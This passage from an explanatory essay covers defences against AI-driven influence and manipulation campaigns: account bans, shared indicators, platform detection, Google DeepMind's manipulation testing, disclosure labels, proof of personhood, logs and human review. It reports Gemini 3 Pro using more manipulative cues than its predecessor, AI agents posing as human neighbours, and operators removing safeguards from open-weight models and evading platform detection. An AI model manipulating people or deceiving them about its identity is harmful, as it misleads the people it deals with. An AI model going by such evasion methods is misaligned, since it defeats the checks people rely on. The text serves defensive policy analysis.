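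Human review and appeals reduce this harm. Google combines automated detection with human review, notifies users of confirmed violations and lets them appeal against restrictions, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. OpenAI also accepts appeals.

### Bans and shared indicators

A ban ends an operator's access only until they open another account. One Bangladeshi operator used 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects them to try again, so it has built detectors for their habits.

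Developers also share indicators (traces such as web domains, account names and server addresses). This helps because each company has different evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) observes that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform". Sharing can catch people who use more than one model. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. In the French agency's case, Anthropic published an identifier that ties about 70 fake news sites to one hosting account. Other companies can use it to find the sites, at least until the operator moves them.

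### Detection by social platforms

Social networks can see when someone created an account, whom it contacts, and whether other accounts post the same things at the same time. They can use these signals to detect manipulation without knowing that a model wrote the posts. In one Chinese network that OpenAI traced, the accounts attacking OpenAI dated from late 2025 and had few posts and hardly any followers. X appears to have suspended all of them without OpenAI's help.

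Operators study these defences. In a work report, another Chinese group discussed how Facebook finds coordinated accounts, and recommended using credible everyday personas and keeping spare accounts. The Iranian agents described by the *New York Times* lasted long enough to gain nearly 80,000 followers, so the platforms miss some networks.

Private messages are harder to police than public posts. Message volume alone may expose an agent that writes to thousands of strangers. But an agent that poses as a neighbour, posts about gardening for a year and then sends one person a friendly message looks like any other user. On an encrypted service such as WhatsApp, the platform can't read the message unless someone reports it, and a recipient who believes the neighbour is real has no reason to do so.

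### Testing models before release

Before releasing a model, developers can also test whether it has become unusually good at manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind would include manipulation among the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", the level at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm can reasonably be expected.

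The company measures how often a model tries to manipulate (propensity) and whether it succeeds (efficacy). To measure propensity, it counts manipulative cues in conversations with people and with a chatbot that plays the user. To measure efficacy, it runs experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues, which compare a persuasive model with flashcards. One such study had 610 British participants.

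Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models were more persuasive than flashcards on most measures, but the difference in persuasiveness between the models was not statistically significant. The test had only a few hundred participants, so it could have missed a modest increase. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation or come near the lower alert threshold that would prompt a closer look.

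A bigger limitation is that the study tested a chatbot in one written conversation. An agent that remembers a person for months might be much more manipulative than it appears in such a test. King wrote in March 2026 that the company would next examine audio, video, images and the abilities of agents. The company also has to judge how an effect on petitions in a study would translate into severe harm outside it.

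Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory". The April update added lower levels for some other risks, so that the company can respond to less extreme dangers earlier, but it added none for manipulation. The framework recommends only moderately strict security for a model that reaches the critical level, because harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

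The framework also lets the company take competitors into account, since releasing a new model may add little risk if an equally capable public model has weaker protections. This is a fair way to describe the risk one company adds, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

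In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI stopped rating models for persuasion before release, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports. It had rated GPT-4o and o1 "medium". Its revised framework concentrates on risks that are severe, measurable and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The campaigning ban is still in the policies that took effect in November 2026.

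Investigations of misuse can reveal what laboratory tests of persuasiveness miss. Most exposed influence operations failed because hardly anyone read them, which a persuasiveness score would not have predicted. But investigations begin after release and cover only the company's own service. If a new model were twice as persuasive as the last one, a test could show it before anyone misused the model, whereas an investigator would have to infer it from the damage.

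### Disclosure and proof of personhood

Anthropic requires chatbots and agents that deal with consumers to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of a session or in the product's interface. Several laws in New York, California and the EU have similar requirements. Disclosure seems to do little to make AI less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. The message had a label saying an AI wrote it, a label saying a human expert wrote it, or no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved. People in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues also knew they were using a chatbot, and a single openly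 persuasive conversation still had a large effect.

Disclosure is more useful when the lie is about identity. The AI characters on the Chinese studio's dating apps earned money because users took them for people. Marta might find an argument about waste policy convincing even if she knew it came from a machine, but she would also know that the machine wasn't a neighbour who had heard what landlords think of troublemakers. Operators who depend on such a lie will ignore a disclosure rule, so someone has to detect the machine first.

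With proof of personhood, people show that they are human, instead of platforms having to identify agents. In one design, an organisation checks a person once and issues a digital credential. The person can then prove cryptographically to a website that they hold a credential without revealing which one. Each website gets a different pseudonym for that person, so websites can't match their records with each other, but each can still stop one person from opening forty accounts. To open that many, the council's agent would need forty people willing to lend their credentials.

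Some people would rent out their credentials, and the dating studio already hired one real person for about every three AI characters. A credential also proves only that a person is behind an account, not who writes the messages.

The privacy risk arises mainly when the organisation issuing credentials checks that nobody registers twice, which usually requires an identity document or a biometric scan. In 2024, regulators in Spain and Hong Kong stopped World, a project that scans people's irises for this purpose, from collecting data there. A government that issues credentials can also refuse them to critics. A website could reduce these risks by accepting credentials from several organisations, but a person could then open one account with each.

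### Data limits, logs, review and appeal

Agents need data to profile people, so platforms can limit how many pages a visitor reads, require a login and let users hide old posts. These measures slow down mass collection, but they protect less against a browser extension like the one an Iranian unit used to harvest identities from inside users' own sessions. Restricting access also makes it harder for people to look for manipulation. X ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers had used to follow how posts spread. In the council's case, such limits would protect residents' posts but not their bill payment records, which the council holds itself.

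Logs of what an agent read, scored and sent would let an investigator connect Marta's complaints, the message and her rise from 31 to 44. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems will require companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months. But the operator usually holds the logs, so an auditor needs access to them. The logs also contain the same sensitive information as the profiles, so residents need protection from anyone else who gets access.

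For decisions about matters such as credit, housing, jobs and public benefits, Anthropic requires its customers to have the AI's recommendation reviewed by a qualified person who has the authority to change it. Customers must also tell the affected person that AI was involved. Where the law allows, a benefits office may skip the human review if the decision is entirely in the applicant's favour, which saves work where a mistake is least likely to hurt the applicant.

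In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Dutch officials reviewed by hand the childcare claims that a model had flagged as high-risk, but they couldn't see why it had flagged them. A reviewer needs the evidence behind a score, enough time to read it and no penalty for disagreeing.

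Appeals can correct individual mistakes without changing the system that makes them. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, which gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work. From 2017, a tribunal member repeatedly ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The government didn't challenge the rulings, but it kept sending debt notices until late 2019. Hundreds of thousands of other people received unlawful debts. An appeals body would have prevented more harm if it could have ordered the agency to recheck every similar case.

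### When the operator runs the model

Account checks, monitoring and bans depend on the developer running the model. When an operator runs an open-weight model privately, the developer may never learn that the operator exists. The model may also stop refusing harmful requests, because Google DeepMind notes that people may be able to remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public. Most of the operators behind the autonomous campaigns in the *New York Times* investigation reportedly removed safeguards this way. Developers also can't recall copies already downloaded.

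Open weights let a hospital analyse records without sending them to a technology company, and let researchers examine the model directly. But they also mean that safeguards on the best commercial models mainly make misuse harder rather than prevent it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training can make small models about as persuasive as large ones, so this protection is particularly weak against misuse for persuasion.

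A ban can also come too late. Ordinary software that a model helped write, such as the Malian surveillance platform, keeps working after the model's developer closes the account.

Defenders of regulation reply that a private model is only one part of an operation. A false neighbour needs an account, a fake newspaper needs a web host, and a fraudster needs a way to collect money. Some evidence suggests that controls at these points work. IntelEye's co-founder said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 social media accounts it bought were usable. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam emails and found that a few banks processed payments for 95% of the advertised drugs, software and counterfeit goods. Spammers could easily replace a website, but finding a new bank was slow and expensive. The dating studio sold its coins inside apps, so app stores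 and payment companies could have cut off its income whichever model it used.

This reply is strongest for fraud and foreign influence operations, which depend on companies they don't control. It is much weaker when a government rates its own residents. Mali's intelligence service can demand data from mobile operators and doesn't depend on paying customers. Marta's council already has the billing records and a budget for the contractor. A social network could delete the false neighbour's account, but the council could still use Marta's score to decide how soon to repair her flat.
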